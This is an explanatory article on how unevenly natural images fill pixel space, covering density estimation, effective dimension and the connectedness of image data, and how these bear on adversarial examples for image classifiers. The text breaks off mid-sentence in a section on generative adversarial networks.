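# The uneven density of image data and adversarial examples

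## Images as points in a space, and what an irregular density means

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. They do well on new photographs, but someone who knows how can make them return a different label, often with high confidence, by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

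Some explanations of this weakness start from the data. Nearly all the images that a grid of pixels could display look like television static, and only a tiny fraction are photographs of recognisable things. Photographs are also spread unevenly, with some parts of the space more crowded than others. This unevenness may lead networks to place the boundaries between classes badly. Several theorems, however, suggest that smooth, spread-out data is the vulnerable case. Deciding between these views requires care about what "density" means in a space with thousands of dimensions, where everyday intuition is unreliable.

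### Pixels, volume and density

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. If each number is between 0 and 1, the image is a point in [0,1]^d, the d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, where d = 3,072. Every possible image of that size is a point in this cube, including random static. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for the larger ImageNet dataset, d is 150,528.

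A set of photographs is then a sample from a probability distribution over the cube. The density at a point is the probability per unit volume there. The probability of a region is the sum of density times volume over all the small pieces that make it up. If all pictures were equally likely, the density would be 1 everywhere.

Volumes become extreme in high dimensions. A cube with sides of 0.1 fills a hundredth of the unit cube in two dimensions, a thousandth in three, and 10^−1000 in 1,000. A uniform distribution over the small cube in 1,000 dimensions would therefore have a density of 10^1000 there. Numbers this large are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) uses decibels per dimension (dB/dim), which is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of dimensions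 d. For any d, the uniform distribution over the unit cube has a density of 0 dB/dim, and the one over the small cube has a density of 10 dB/dim inside it. An increase of 10 dB/dim means the density is 10^d times higher.

The support of a distribution is the part of the space where its probability lies. In the strict mathematical sense, this includes every region of positive density, however small that density is, which is too broad for our purpose. *StressDream* (2026) points out that a Gaussian (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions) has full support in this sense, yet most of its probability lies in a small subset of the space. We therefore use "empty region" to mean one where natural images almost never occur, even if a model gives it a density slightly above zero.

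Support can also be thin, like a sheet of paper in a room. The effective dimension is the number of directions in which data spread around a given image at a given scale. The paper has an effective dimension of two, or three at scales small enough for its thickness to matter. The codimension is the number of remaining directions, which is one when the paper is treated as two-dimensional.

### The Gaussian shell

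The standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions shows how far density and probability can come apart. To draw a sample from it, one draws 1,000 independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at distance r from the centre is

p = (2π)^(−500) · e^(−r²/2)

which is highest at the centre and falls in every direction.

The samples lie far from the centre. The square of each of the 1,000 numbers averages 1, so r² is about 1,000 and r is about 31.6. The density at that radius is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^500, or roughly 10^217.

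The greater volume far from the centre more than makes up for the lower density there. The points at distance r form a sphere whose surface grows as r^999, so the probability of landing at distance r is proportional to r^999 · e^(−r²/2). This product peaks at r = √999, again about 31.6. On the sphere of half that radius, the density is e^375 times higher, but the surface is 2^999 (about e^692) times smaller, so the probability of landing at that distance is about e^317 times lower. *A Conceptual Introduction to Markov Chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2019) calls the region where the samples gather a "Gaussian shell". The shell is thin. *SunBURST* (2026) puts the standard deviation of the radius at about 0.71 in any number of dimensions, so nearly every sample here lies at a distance between 29 and 34, even though the density is highest at the centre.

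Points on the shell all have nearly the same density when it is measured per dimension. The natural logarithm of the density has a standard deviation of about 22 across samples, which corresponds to a factor of several billion in the density itself but only 0.1 dB/dim. Density varies far more among real photographs. Guth and colleagues estimate a range of 34.4 dB/dim among ImageNet pictures.

The Gaussian also has measure concentration, meaning that almost all probability lies within a small distance of any set that holds a sizeable share of it. Half of the samples, for instance, have a first coordinate below zero, and 99.9% of all samples lie within a distance of 3 of that region, although two samples are typically about 45 apart. Some papers also use "concentrated" to describe a localised distribution, one that puts most of its probability in a region of very small volume, so the two properties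 are easy to confuse. The uniform distribution over the unit cube has measure concentration but is as far from localised as a distribution on the cube can be.

### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the density of natural images "non-smooth" or "irregular" may mean any of four things:

- density values differ greatly from one real image to another;
- most of the space is nearly empty;
- the dense regions are cut off from one another, like islands;
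- density changes sharply over small distances.

The claims are easy to confuse, but they can hold separately. Suppose that a distribution spreads half its probability evenly over the unit cube in 1,000 dimensions and the other half evenly over a small cube, with sides of 0.1, somewhere inside it. The density at half the samples is then about 10^1000 times the density at the rest. Yet no part of the space is empty, and the small cube is not an island, because populated space surrounds it. Removing the background half leaves every sample with the same density and almost the entire space empty, but there are still no islands, because there is only one dense region. Islands would require a second small cube, separated from the first by empty space.

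The claims about uneven density and emptiness therefore need separate evidence. Density estimates at many real photographs can show how much the density varies among them, but not what lies between them. Measuring emptiness requires estimating what share of the cube's volume natural images take up.

A stretch of low density on the straight line between two photographs is weak evidence that they lie on separate islands, since a curved path may go around it. A region can also hold very little of the probability without being a dip in density. Guth and colleagues give the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions with the same centre but different widths. The samples lie on two shells, one inside the other, with hardly any between. But the density falls steadily from the centre outwards, so it rises all the way along a path inwards from the outer shell to the inner one.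 Even so, the lack of samples between the shells caused a standard estimation method to get their relative densities wrong, although it recovered the slope of the density where there were data.

Sharp change is the hardest of the four to define, because it depends on the direction of the step and on the unit. The standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is mathematically smooth, with derivatives of every order. Yet from a typical sample, a step of length 1 straight towards the centre multiplies the density by about e^31, more than ten trillion. A step of the same length in a random direction usually changes it by less than a factor of five. Spread over the 1,000 dimensions, e^31 is only 0.13 dB/dim. A claim that density changes sharply around photographs therefore means little unless it specifies a distance, a direction and a scale. For adversarial examples, the relevant distance is the size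 of change that an attacker may make.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with tiny perturbations chosen by an optimisation procedure to raise the network's error. On AlexNet, a leading network of the time, an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, was enough to cause errors.

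An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. Two measures of the size of the change are common. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many others change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm.

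The usual L∞ limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so the attacker may change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight brightness steps. Changing every value by the full eight steps moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Two random points in the cube are about 22.6 apart, thirteen times as far. For ImageNet, the usual L∞ limit is 4/255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under every tested attack within the budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note that measured values are upper bounds, because an undiscovered, stronger attack could lower them. One standard network in their study labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

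Defences have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The most common is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images with their correct labels. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, published from 2018 to 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench. Their mean robust accuracy at 8/255 is 53.44%. The best of them reaches 75.28%, and scores 93.6% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. The gap also remains on ImageNet, where *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong defended classifiers that score 71.0% to 79.7% on unaltered images and 42.2% to 62.3% under attack at 4/255. The achievable maximum may be below 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10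 levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too. The best model on Bunzel's list is still about 15 points below that level, and Salvatore and colleagues describe the problem as unsolved after more than a decade of work.

### Boundaries, and two kinds of pocket

A classifier divides the cube into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the label changes. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example within the budget when the boundary passes closer to it than ε and a person would still give the changed image its original label. Robust accuracy therefore measures the boundary only near test images. Reznik and colleagues stress that adversarial training is similarly limited, because it does not directly determine where boundaries should lie farther from the images.

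The Bayes-optimal classifier is the theoretical standard. It gives every input its most probable label under the true distribution, so no classifier can have a lower error rate on inputs from that distribution. If cats and dogs are equally common, it labels each point as whichever animal's pictures have the higher density there, and its boundary runs where the two densities are equal.

The Bayes-optimal classifier's label at a point depends only on the ratio of the two class densities there, so multiplying both by 10^1000 throughout a region would change no labels in it. Large differences in overall density therefore don't by themselves move the classifier's boundary. Any harm they do must arise in another way, for example because a network learns from a finite number of pictures and has almost none from low-density regions. The Bayes-optimal classifier also need not be robust, because it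 is defined as minimizing ordinary error, not error under perturbations of limited size.

The word "pocket" has caused a good deal of confusion because it can refer to either data density or classifier errors. A density pocket is a small region where the data density is much higher than around it, and it exists whether or not anyone trains a classifier. An error pocket is a small region where a classifier gives the wrong label, and a differently trained network may have its error pockets elsewhere. The small cube with the uniform background is a density pocket, but a classifier that labels everything in and around it correctly has no error pocket there. A network trained on perfectly uniform data can still have error pockets.

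Error pockets can be very hard to hit by accident. Szegedy and colleagues attacked a small network for handwritten digits and reduced its accuracy to zero with an average distortion of 0.058. Random noise of nearly twice that size, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors in the same network. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold "represented by the network". People have since mistaken this for a statement about image data.

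Terminology in later work adds to the confusion. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, uses "density" for how close together the samples of a class lie, and reports that adversarial examples commonly occur in low-density regions. This finding describes where errors occur, but does not show whether the data have density pockets or whether uneven density caused the errors. Finding density pockets requires an estimate of the density of the images themselves, whereas error pockets are found by attacking a particular classifier.

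## How unevenly natural images fill the space

### Counting small patches

The simplest way to estimate a density is to divide the space into cells and count the samples in each. This fails for whole photographs. A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions, and dividing each in half gives 2^4096 cells, or about 10^1,233, so nearly every photograph in any dataset would have a cell to itself.

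Early claims that natural images fill little of image space rested on the observation that random images made on a computer never look like natural scenes. Ruderman (1994) inferred from this that natural images take up an "infinitesimally small" volume of the 65,536-dimensional space of 256 by 256 pictures. The argument shows that the volume is small but doesn't provide an estimate of its size.

Counting works for very small pieces of an image. Lee, Pedersen and Mumford (2003), in *The Nonlinear Statistics of High-Contrast Patches in Natural Images*, collected about 4.2 million patches of 3 by 3 pixels from 4,167 photographs, keeping only the fifth with the highest contrast. They took the logarithm of the pixel values, subtracted each patch's mean and divided by its contrast. Fixing the mean and the contrast removes two of the nine degrees of freedom, so every patch becomes a point on a seven-dimensional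 sphere. They then divided the sphere into 17,520 cells of roughly equal size. If the patches were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 240, but most of them gathered in clusters and along curved surfaces of low dimension. Blurred straight edges, for example, form a two-dimensional surface, because each edge has an orientation and a position. Patches from laser range scans, in which each value is a distance, had a clearly different distribution, although the two kinds of image have similar simpler statistics.

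This evidence of uneven density requires very little modelling, but it covers only nine pixels at a time. It also leaves out the low-contrast regions that make up most of a typical photograph. Lee and colleagues suspected that these regions follow a different distribution, perhaps close to a Gaussian.

### Estimating a density by adding noise

For whole pictures, a model has to take the place of counting. A neural network can take an image x and return a number U(x), which defines a density

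p(x) = e^(−U(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the total probability 1. Finding Z means adding up e^(−U) over the entire image space, which is out of reach in 4,096 dimensions. Leaving Z out is no solution either, since a network rewarded for high density at the training images could then simply raise it everywhere.

The gradient of log p with respect to the image, called the score, avoids this difficulty because the gradient of a constant is zero. A network can learn the score from noisy images. If y is a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of variance t in every pixel, then the gradient of U at y equals the average of (y − x)/t over all the clean images that could have produced y. A network that can estimate the noise in a picture can therefore also estimate the gradient of U there. Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from static and removing noise in many small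 steps, learn this way.

The difference in density between two images is the sum of the slopes along a path between them. If the path crosses a region without training images, nothing constrains the network's slopes there, so learning the slopes alone may not give the right difference. This happened with the two nested Gaussian shells described earlier. Guth and colleagues set the shells' standard deviations to 1 and 4, so the 100,000 samples lay near radii of 32 and 126, with densities about 6 dB/dim apart. Even with training at many noise levels, the network's estimate of this difference depended on its random initial weights.

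Their remedy, dual score matching, adds a second gradient. As t grows, the noise blurs the shells until they merge and samples fill the gap. A path can therefore start at the inner shell, rise to a high noise level, cross over, and come back down at the outer shell. Following it requires the rate at which U changes with the noise level:

∂U/∂t = average of [ d/(2t) − |y − x|²/(2t²) ]

again over the clean images that could have produced y. The bracket is positive where y lies unusually close to such images, since more noise thins out the density there. It is negative where y lies unusually far from them, since more noise brings probability in. The network is a modified denoiser, and training minimises its squared errors in both gradients together, over noise variances from 10^−9 to 10^3 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

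Matching gradients determines U only up to a constant, which Guth and colleagues fix at high noise. At t = 10^3, the noise has a standard deviation about 32 times the whole range from black to white, so the image hardly matters and the distribution is practically a Gaussian, for which the average of −log p is (d/2) · ln(2πe·t). They shift U by a constant so that its average matches this value. Adding noise redistributes probability without changing the total, so the same constant holds at every noise level, including zero. On the nested shells, this procedure recovers the true density.

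*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method by letting the noise be stronger in some pixels or spatial frequencies than in others. It again fixes the constant at high noise, and it uses the densities to restore blurred and incomplete pictures. Two of the four researchers, Guth and Simoncelli, also worked on the original method, so the paper is not an independent check on the method's density values.

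### The share of the space that images fill

Guth and colleagues applied their model to a greyscale version of ImageNet64, which is ImageNet scaled down to 64 by 64 pixels. The average log density over its 50,000 test images is 11.4 dB/dim.

A density of 11.4 dB/dim is 10^(1.14 × 4,096), or about 10^4,670. If every image had exactly this density, images would fill a volume of about 10^−4,670, compared with 1 for the whole cube, because density times volume must equal the total probability of 1.

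The same figure can be used to estimate the number of ImageNet-like pictures. With 256 brightness levels, each pixel takes 8 bits, so there are 2^(8 × 4,096), or about 10^9,860, possible images of 4,096 pixels. A density of 11.4 dB/dim corresponds to 3.8 bits per pixel, which leaves 4.2 of the 8. Guth and colleagues therefore estimate that there are about 2^(4.2 × 4,096), or 10^5,180, ImageNet-like pictures at this resolution, which is a tiny fraction of the possible images.

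Both results assume that every photograph is close to the average, which is true of samples from a Gaussian but not of photographs.

### How much the density varies

The test images span a density range of 34.4 dB/dim. Over 4,096 dimensions, this makes the densest photograph 10^(3.44 × 4,096), or about 10^14,000, times as dense as the least dense.

Images with such low density still appear in the dataset because probability is density times volume, and they come from a far larger volume. Each end of the density range contains at least one of 50,000 images, so neither end can plausibly hold much less than one part in 50,000 of the probability. The probabilities of the two ends therefore differ by only a few powers of ten, while their densities differ by about 14,000 powers of ten. The low-density region must then have roughly 10^14,000 times the volume, which offsets its lower density almost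 exactly. This is equivalent to being about 2,750 times wider in each of the 4,096 dimensions.

The densest photographs show small objects on blank, often white, backgrounds. The least dense are full of fine texture, like that of foliage or gravel. The examples that Guth and colleagues picked out range from about 2.5 to 37 dB/dim, compared with −1.4 for random static and 47.5 for a plain grey square. The least dense photograph is only about 4 dB/dim above static, but its density is still 10^1,600 times higher. Denser images can also be compressed more, since an ideal code gives the shortest descriptions to the most probable images. With such a code, the photograph at 2.5 dB/dim would still need about 7.2 of its 8 bits per pixel.

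Brightness has almost no effect on the estimated density, while higher contrast lowers it. Contrast can matter so much because halving the contrast of every picture in a set halves the set's extent in nearly every dimension, which divides its volume by about 2^4096 and raises its density by 3 dB/dim. Lee and colleagues had given all their patches the same contrast and still found clusters, so contrast is not the only source of unevenness. Guth and colleagues also measured sparsity, using wavelet coefficients, which record local differences between light and dark at several scales. Sparse images, which have few large coefficients and many near zero, have higher densities, and this simple measure accounts for a good part of the variation.

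The distribution of the log densities has a distinctive shape, with a steep lower side and a long tail towards high values. A Gumbel distribution fits it well. This is the curve that describes the largest of many independent random numbers, and its cumulative form is

share of images with log density below L = exp(−e^(−(L − 9.57)/3.17))

with L in dB/dim. The fitted curve has a mean of 11.4, as it should, and a standard deviation of 4.1. For a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation would be about 0.05. Ninety per cent of photographs lie between 6.1 and 19.0 dB/dim on this curve, and even across that middle range the density changes by a factor of about 10^5,300.

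Because of this spread, the volume of natural images depends on how many of the lower-density photographs are included. The smallest region that holds half of the photographs reaches down to a density of about 10.7 dB/dim and has a volume of around 10^−4,400. The smallest region that holds 95% reaches down to 6.1 dB/dim and has a volume of around 10^−2,500, about 10^1,900 times as large. The two regions contain about 10^5,500 and 10^7,400 8-bit pictures, respectively. Since any actual count depends on which photographs are included, the figure of 10^5,180 is best read as a measure of average information content. The cube is almost entirely empty by any of these figures.

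It is still unclear why the curve should be a Gumbel. Models that build an image out of independent components give a narrow bell curve for the log density, because many small contributions add up. Guth and colleagues mention one simple model that does produce a Gumbel. Its distribution is the same in all directions, and the distance r from the centre follows an exponential law. In high dimensions, the model's log density per dimension is close to −log r plus a constant, and the negative logarithm of an exponential variable has a Gumbel distribution. But this model fixes the scale of the curve at 4.34 dB/dim, compared with the measured 3.17, so it is at best a partial explanation.

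Models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, give the same lopsided shape as was found with ImageNet, though outliers spoil the fit. In CelebA, some of the low outliers are corrupted files. The high outliers in CIFAR-10 are greyscale pictures. This makes sense in a colour dataset, because a greyscale picture has three equal colour values at every pixel and so varies in only a third of the dimensions.

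### How far to trust the estimates

A network could arrive at these densities by memorising its training images. To test for this, Guth and colleagues trained two models on sets with no images in common and compared the densities they gave to the same images. With 10 or 100 training images per model, the densities differed greatly. The gap shrank as the training sets grew, though the models needed the most data to agree on high-density images. With 100,000 training images each, the two models gave nearly the same density to every image.

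The remaining disagreement, about 0.1 dB/dim, is tiny compared with the range of 34.4, so neither the ordering of photographs by density nor the size of the spread depends on which images the model was trained on. But over 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 dB/dim amounts to a factor of 10^41 in density, which makes the estimates useless for determining how common a subject is. If a dataset held twice as many pictures of cats, their density would double, a change of only 0.0007 dB/dim. Guth and colleagues calculate that estimating such frequencies to within 10% would require a precision of about 0.0002 dB/dim. A photograph's density depends almost entirely on how much volume similar photographs take up, so a rare kind of picture can easily have a higher density than a common one.

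The two models could also share an error that their agreement would not reveal, since they have the same architecture and training objective. Two results give some indirect evidence against a large shared error. The method recovers the known density of the nested shells, and on colour ImageNet64 it needs an average of 3.36 bits per dimension to describe a test image, within the range of 2.99 to 3.81 for seven other models. The comparison with other models is loose, because differences in preprocessing and in how the figure is calculated can shift it by half a bit or more.

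Guth and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a small training error implies a good approximation to the true log density. The estimates are unconstrained away from the data, where the model saw no examples, so the values for photographs are more trustworthy than those for static or a plain grey square. The densities also may not add up to exactly 1.

The ratio of 10^14,000 partly reflects how the model handles detail finer than the pixels record. A stored 8-bit picture represents a small cube with sides of 1/256. The cube's probability cannot exceed 1, so its average density cannot exceed 256^d, or 24.1 dB/dim. On the fitted Gumbel curve, about 1% of photographs lie above this limit, including those at the extreme of 37 dB/dim. Their estimated densities must depend on variation within a single brightness step. The middle 90% of photographs lie below the limit, so their spread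 of 10^5,300 doesn't have this problem.

### How many directions are open around an image

Density describes how crowded a spot is, but not the shape of the crowd. To find the number of directions in which images spread around a given picture x, Guth and colleagues add noise of variance t to it, producing y, and look at how well an ideal denoiser could undo the damage. They define the effective dimension as

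d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) · E|x − x̂(y)|²

where x̂(y) is the average of all clean images that could have produced y, and E averages over the noise.

The formula works as a count because the noise has an average squared size of t in each direction. In directions where natural images do not vary, any deviation is noise, and the denoiser removes it. In directions where they vary freely, the denoiser can't separate noise from real differences between images, so an error of about t remains. Dividing the total error by t therefore gives the number of free directions. A direction in which the data have a Gaussian spread of variance v contributes v/(v + t) on average, which is nearly 1 when v is much larger than t and nearly 0 when v is much smaller. The count therefore depends on the scale, as it did with the thickness of the sheet of paper.

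The same number follows from how fast the density falls as noise is added, since it falls faster where more directions are empty. In *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025) prove that as the noise vanishes, the slope of the log density against the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation tends to minus the codimension. Their proof assumes that the data lie on smooth surfaces, possibly several separate ones of different dimensions. An earlier proof covered only flat surfaces.

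The limit itself is of little use for digital photographs. A collection of 8-bit images is a finite set of points, which has dimension 0 at a fine enough scale. The model of Guth and colleagues instead has the full 4,096 dimensions at the finest scales, because by construction it gives every point a positive density. The dimension is informative at scales coarser than a brightness step (a variance of about 10^−5) and finer than the differences between whole photographs.

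At noise variances from 10^−9 to 10^−2, Guth and colleagues find that effective dimensions vary across images over nearly the whole possible range. High-density images have few open directions even at small scales, while low-density images have almost all 4,096 even at fairly large ones. This fits the earlier conclusion about volume. The neighbourhood of a low-density image extends in more directions and so has more volume, which offsets the lower density and makes the probability around the two kinds of image similar in order of magnitude. The scales relevant to adversarial examples also fall within this range, since changing every pixel value by 8/255 gives a mean squared change of about 10^−3.

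The manifold hypothesis, a common assumption in machine learning, is that natural images lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. These results support the hypothesis for a sparse picture with a blank background but not for a densely textured one. Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions they find are still too high to explain how networks learn the distribution from so few examples.

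### Dimension from nearest neighbours

Most earlier work estimated far smaller dimensions, usually in the tens, from the distances between images in a dataset. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as r^d, so we can estimate d from the ratio of the distances to the second and the first neighbour. The chance that this ratio exceeds μ is μ^(−d). The median ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.02 in thirty, so in high dimensions the two neighbours are almost equally far away and small distortions in the distances can greatly change the estimate.

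Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) examine one such distortion in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*. They start from a method that compares the distances to an image's neighbours, and the angles between those neighbours, with samples from simulated balls of every candidate dimension. They run it in its original form and in a form that ignores differences in the average direction of the angles. The table gives their results for single classes of images. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

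| Image class | Two nearest neighbours | Distances and angles, original | Distances and angles, average angle ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 3 | 14.9 | 20.4 | 20.2 |
| MNIST, digit 7 | 12.2 | 14.4 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, bird | 25.6 | 18.8 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cat | 26.1 | 21.2 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet, koala | 31.3 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
| ImageNet, butterfly | 36.1 | 28.1 | 58.8 |

The versions of the method agree on the digits but not on the photographs, and Huang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to unequal contrast. Low-contrast pictures lie closer to the average image, so they are the nearest neighbours of many other pictures. These neighbours lie in similar directions from a high-contrast picture, so the angles between them are narrower than in any of the simulated balls. The original method penalises high dimensions most for this mismatch. In a test on artificial data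 with 70 dimensions and randomly varying amplitude, it gave an estimate of 22.8. Ignoring the average angle raised the estimate to 66.7. Keeping the original method but dividing out the known amplitudes raised it to 71.9.

Estimates for real photographs shift in the same way. When Huang and colleagues subtracted each koala picture's mean and divided by its standard deviation, the two estimates rose from 24.9 and 45.0 to 72.2 and 70.0. A routine change of contrast can therefore nearly triple an estimate, but this doesn't show that 70 is correct, because the true value for koalas is unknown.

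Diffusion-based methods also tend to give higher values. Huang and colleagues quote nearest-neighbour ranges from Pope and colleagues of 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on the number of neighbours. For MNIST, they also quote diffusion-based estimates from Stanczuk and colleagues of 66 to 152, depending on the digit.

Differences in scale probably explain much of the gap between these figures and the thousands of dimensions that Guth and colleagues find around textured images. Even the nearest neighbour of a photograph in a dataset is usually a very different picture, so neighbour-based methods measure the data at a coarse scale. They also tend to underestimate the dimension when it is high, because the neighbours are then spread over a sizeable part of the distribution. Noise can probe much closer to a picture than its nearest neighbour in the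 dataset. When the noise is very large, the effective dimension in the model of Guth and colleagues also falls towards zero.

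## Whether dense regions are isolated

A dense region is an island if every path from it to other dense regions crosses much lower density. Proving that two photographs lie on separate islands requires ruling out every possible path between them, whereas a single path is enough to prove that they don't, if the density along it never falls much below that of the less dense photograph.

### Straight paths and curved ones

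The simplest path between two pictures, x₁ and x₂, is a straight line, which fades the first into the second. The picture at each point is (1 − α)·x₁ + α·x₂, where α goes from 0 to 1. At α = 0.1, the second picture is faintly visible over the first.

Guth and colleagues arranged a handful of example pictures in order of density, blended each with the next, and computed the density of the blends. When both pictures have medium or high density, mixing even a little of one into the other lowers the density sharply. In their detailed results, blending raises density only for the least dense pictures, although they write in their main text that it typically does so.

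The sharp drop makes sense because a picture in a dense region, such as a small bird on a white background, can change in only a few ways and still look like a photograph. It would no longer look like one if a faint copy of another picture showed in the white background.

Two overlaid pictures of gravel look like a third picture of gravel with slightly less contrast, and lower contrast means higher density. If the two textures are unrelated and have equal contrast, an even blend has about 0.71 times that contrast. The lower contrast alone would raise the density by about 1.5 dB/dim, which fits the slight increase that Guth and colleagues found.

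A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The drop in density between the denser pictures shows that the dense part of image space is not convex. It doesn't show that the dense part is split into isolated regions, since a crescent is also not convex but is in one piece.

A better path between any two photographs goes through plain grey. Lowering the first picture's contrast gradually turns it into a uniform grey square, and the second picture then appears as its contrast increases from zero. In the model of Guth and colleagues, the density rises on the way to grey and falls on the way to the second picture, so it never drops below that of the less dense photograph. Guth and colleagues call the support star-shaped, which means that the straight line from one central point to any other point in the support stays inside it. The support in this model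 is therefore connected, although it isn't convex.

They also tried to climb from ten images to denser ones nearby, taking 1,000 small steps in the direction that raised density fastest. One photograph rose from 12.4 to 20.6 dB/dim and became smoother. Photographs that started at 21.6 dB/dim or more did not rise at all. Lowering their contrast does raise their density, however, so they are not at isolated peaks, and the climb may have missed the way up. Guth and colleagues report numerical instabilities around dense images, and steps of a fixed size can easily overshoot a narrow ridge.

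The network's design may partly explain the connectedness. Guth and colleagues built it so that multiplying every pixel value by λ multiplies U, the negative log density before they fix its constant, by approximately λ². If this held exactly, the density would only rise or only fall as a picture darkened to black, whatever the training data. Any two photographs would then be connected by a path through black along which the density never drops below its lowest value at black and the two photographs. This argument doesn't cover the paths through grey, but they are similar enough that they should be checked with another model.

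Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) give a partial answer in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*. They blurred 192 photographs from FFHQ, a collection of faces, to six different strengths and measured the density in a separately developed diffusion model. Blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. A path between two faces could therefore start by blurring the first and end by sharpening the second, with density on both stretches higher than in the original photographs. The density in the middle of the path, between the two heavily blurred faces, has not been measured.

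A dense path can still run through places where there are almost no photographs. Halving the contrast of a set of pictures shrinks its volume so much that the density has to rise by 3.01 dB/dim for the faded versions to be as common as the originals. If it rises by only 2.9 dB/dim, the faded versions are rarer by a factor of about 10^45. Similarly, the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian has the highest density but almost no samples. The probability could therefore be split into separate pieces even though the density never dips between them.

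### Evidence for separate pieces

Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate smooth surfaces, or manifolds, which can have different numbers of dimensions. They give the example of handwritten digits. One can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but would expect to pass through shapes that are neither digit when deforming a 2 into an 8.

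Brown and colleagues test for gaps indirectly, using image generators. Many generators use a continuous function to turn random noise into pictures. The noise comes from a connected region, which a continuous function can stretch or fold but cannot tear. They prove that the support of the generated images must therefore also be connected. If the real images form separate regions, a single generator that covers them all has to produce some images in the gaps, whereas separate generators for each region do not.

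They compared one generator for a whole dataset with a set of generators, one per class, using the same total amount of computation. The set has more parameters, so they also trained a set on randomly chosen groups of pictures. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains pictures of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

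| Dataset | One generator | One per random group | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| SVHN | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 |

Splitting by class clearly helped on three of the five datasets. On SVHN, the random groups did best, and the standard errors for the single generator and the class generators were 12.2 and 15.2, larger than the difference between their scores. On CIFAR-100, splitting by class made the results much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having too few pictures per class. When a clustering algorithm chose the groups instead, the score on CIFAR-100 was 134.3, better than with a single generator.

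Brown and colleagues consider gaps between the classes the simplest explanation for the improvement. But the pictures in one class are also more alike than those in the whole dataset, which would make them easier to model even if the classes touched. The random groups can't rule this out, because each contains the full variety of the dataset. Brown and colleagues also say that classes only approximate the pieces, and that 1s and 7s, for example, might belong to the same one. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) simplifies this to say that different classes have disconnected supports, which is more than the experiments establish.

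The second part of the hypothesis, that dimension varies, has better support. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class from the distances between neighbouring pictures and found a wide range within every dataset except SVHN. These estimates probably also reflect differences in contrast, which strongly affected the nearest-neighbour estimates of Huang and colleagues. However, Guth and colleagues found much larger variation with a different method, which also suggests that dimension varies. A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so this variation is evidence against a single manifold, but it is not evidence of gaps. For example, a balloon on a string is all one piece, although the balloon is two-dimensional and the string is one-dimensional. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their hypothesis leaves out this kind of variation within a piece.

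Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculate how many bad images a generator must produce if there are gaps in the real data. They study generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network is trained to tell real images from generated ones and the generator is trained to make images that the first network classifies as real. Suppose that moving the generator's input noise by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L. If the real data lie in two equal pieces a distance D apart, the noise that produces one piece must be at least D/L away from the noise that produces the other. Noise between them produces images in the gap.

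The noise is Gaussian, and a theorem about Gaussians gives the least probability that such a strip can hold. If the generator produces both pieces equally often, the share α of its images that fall on the real data satisfies

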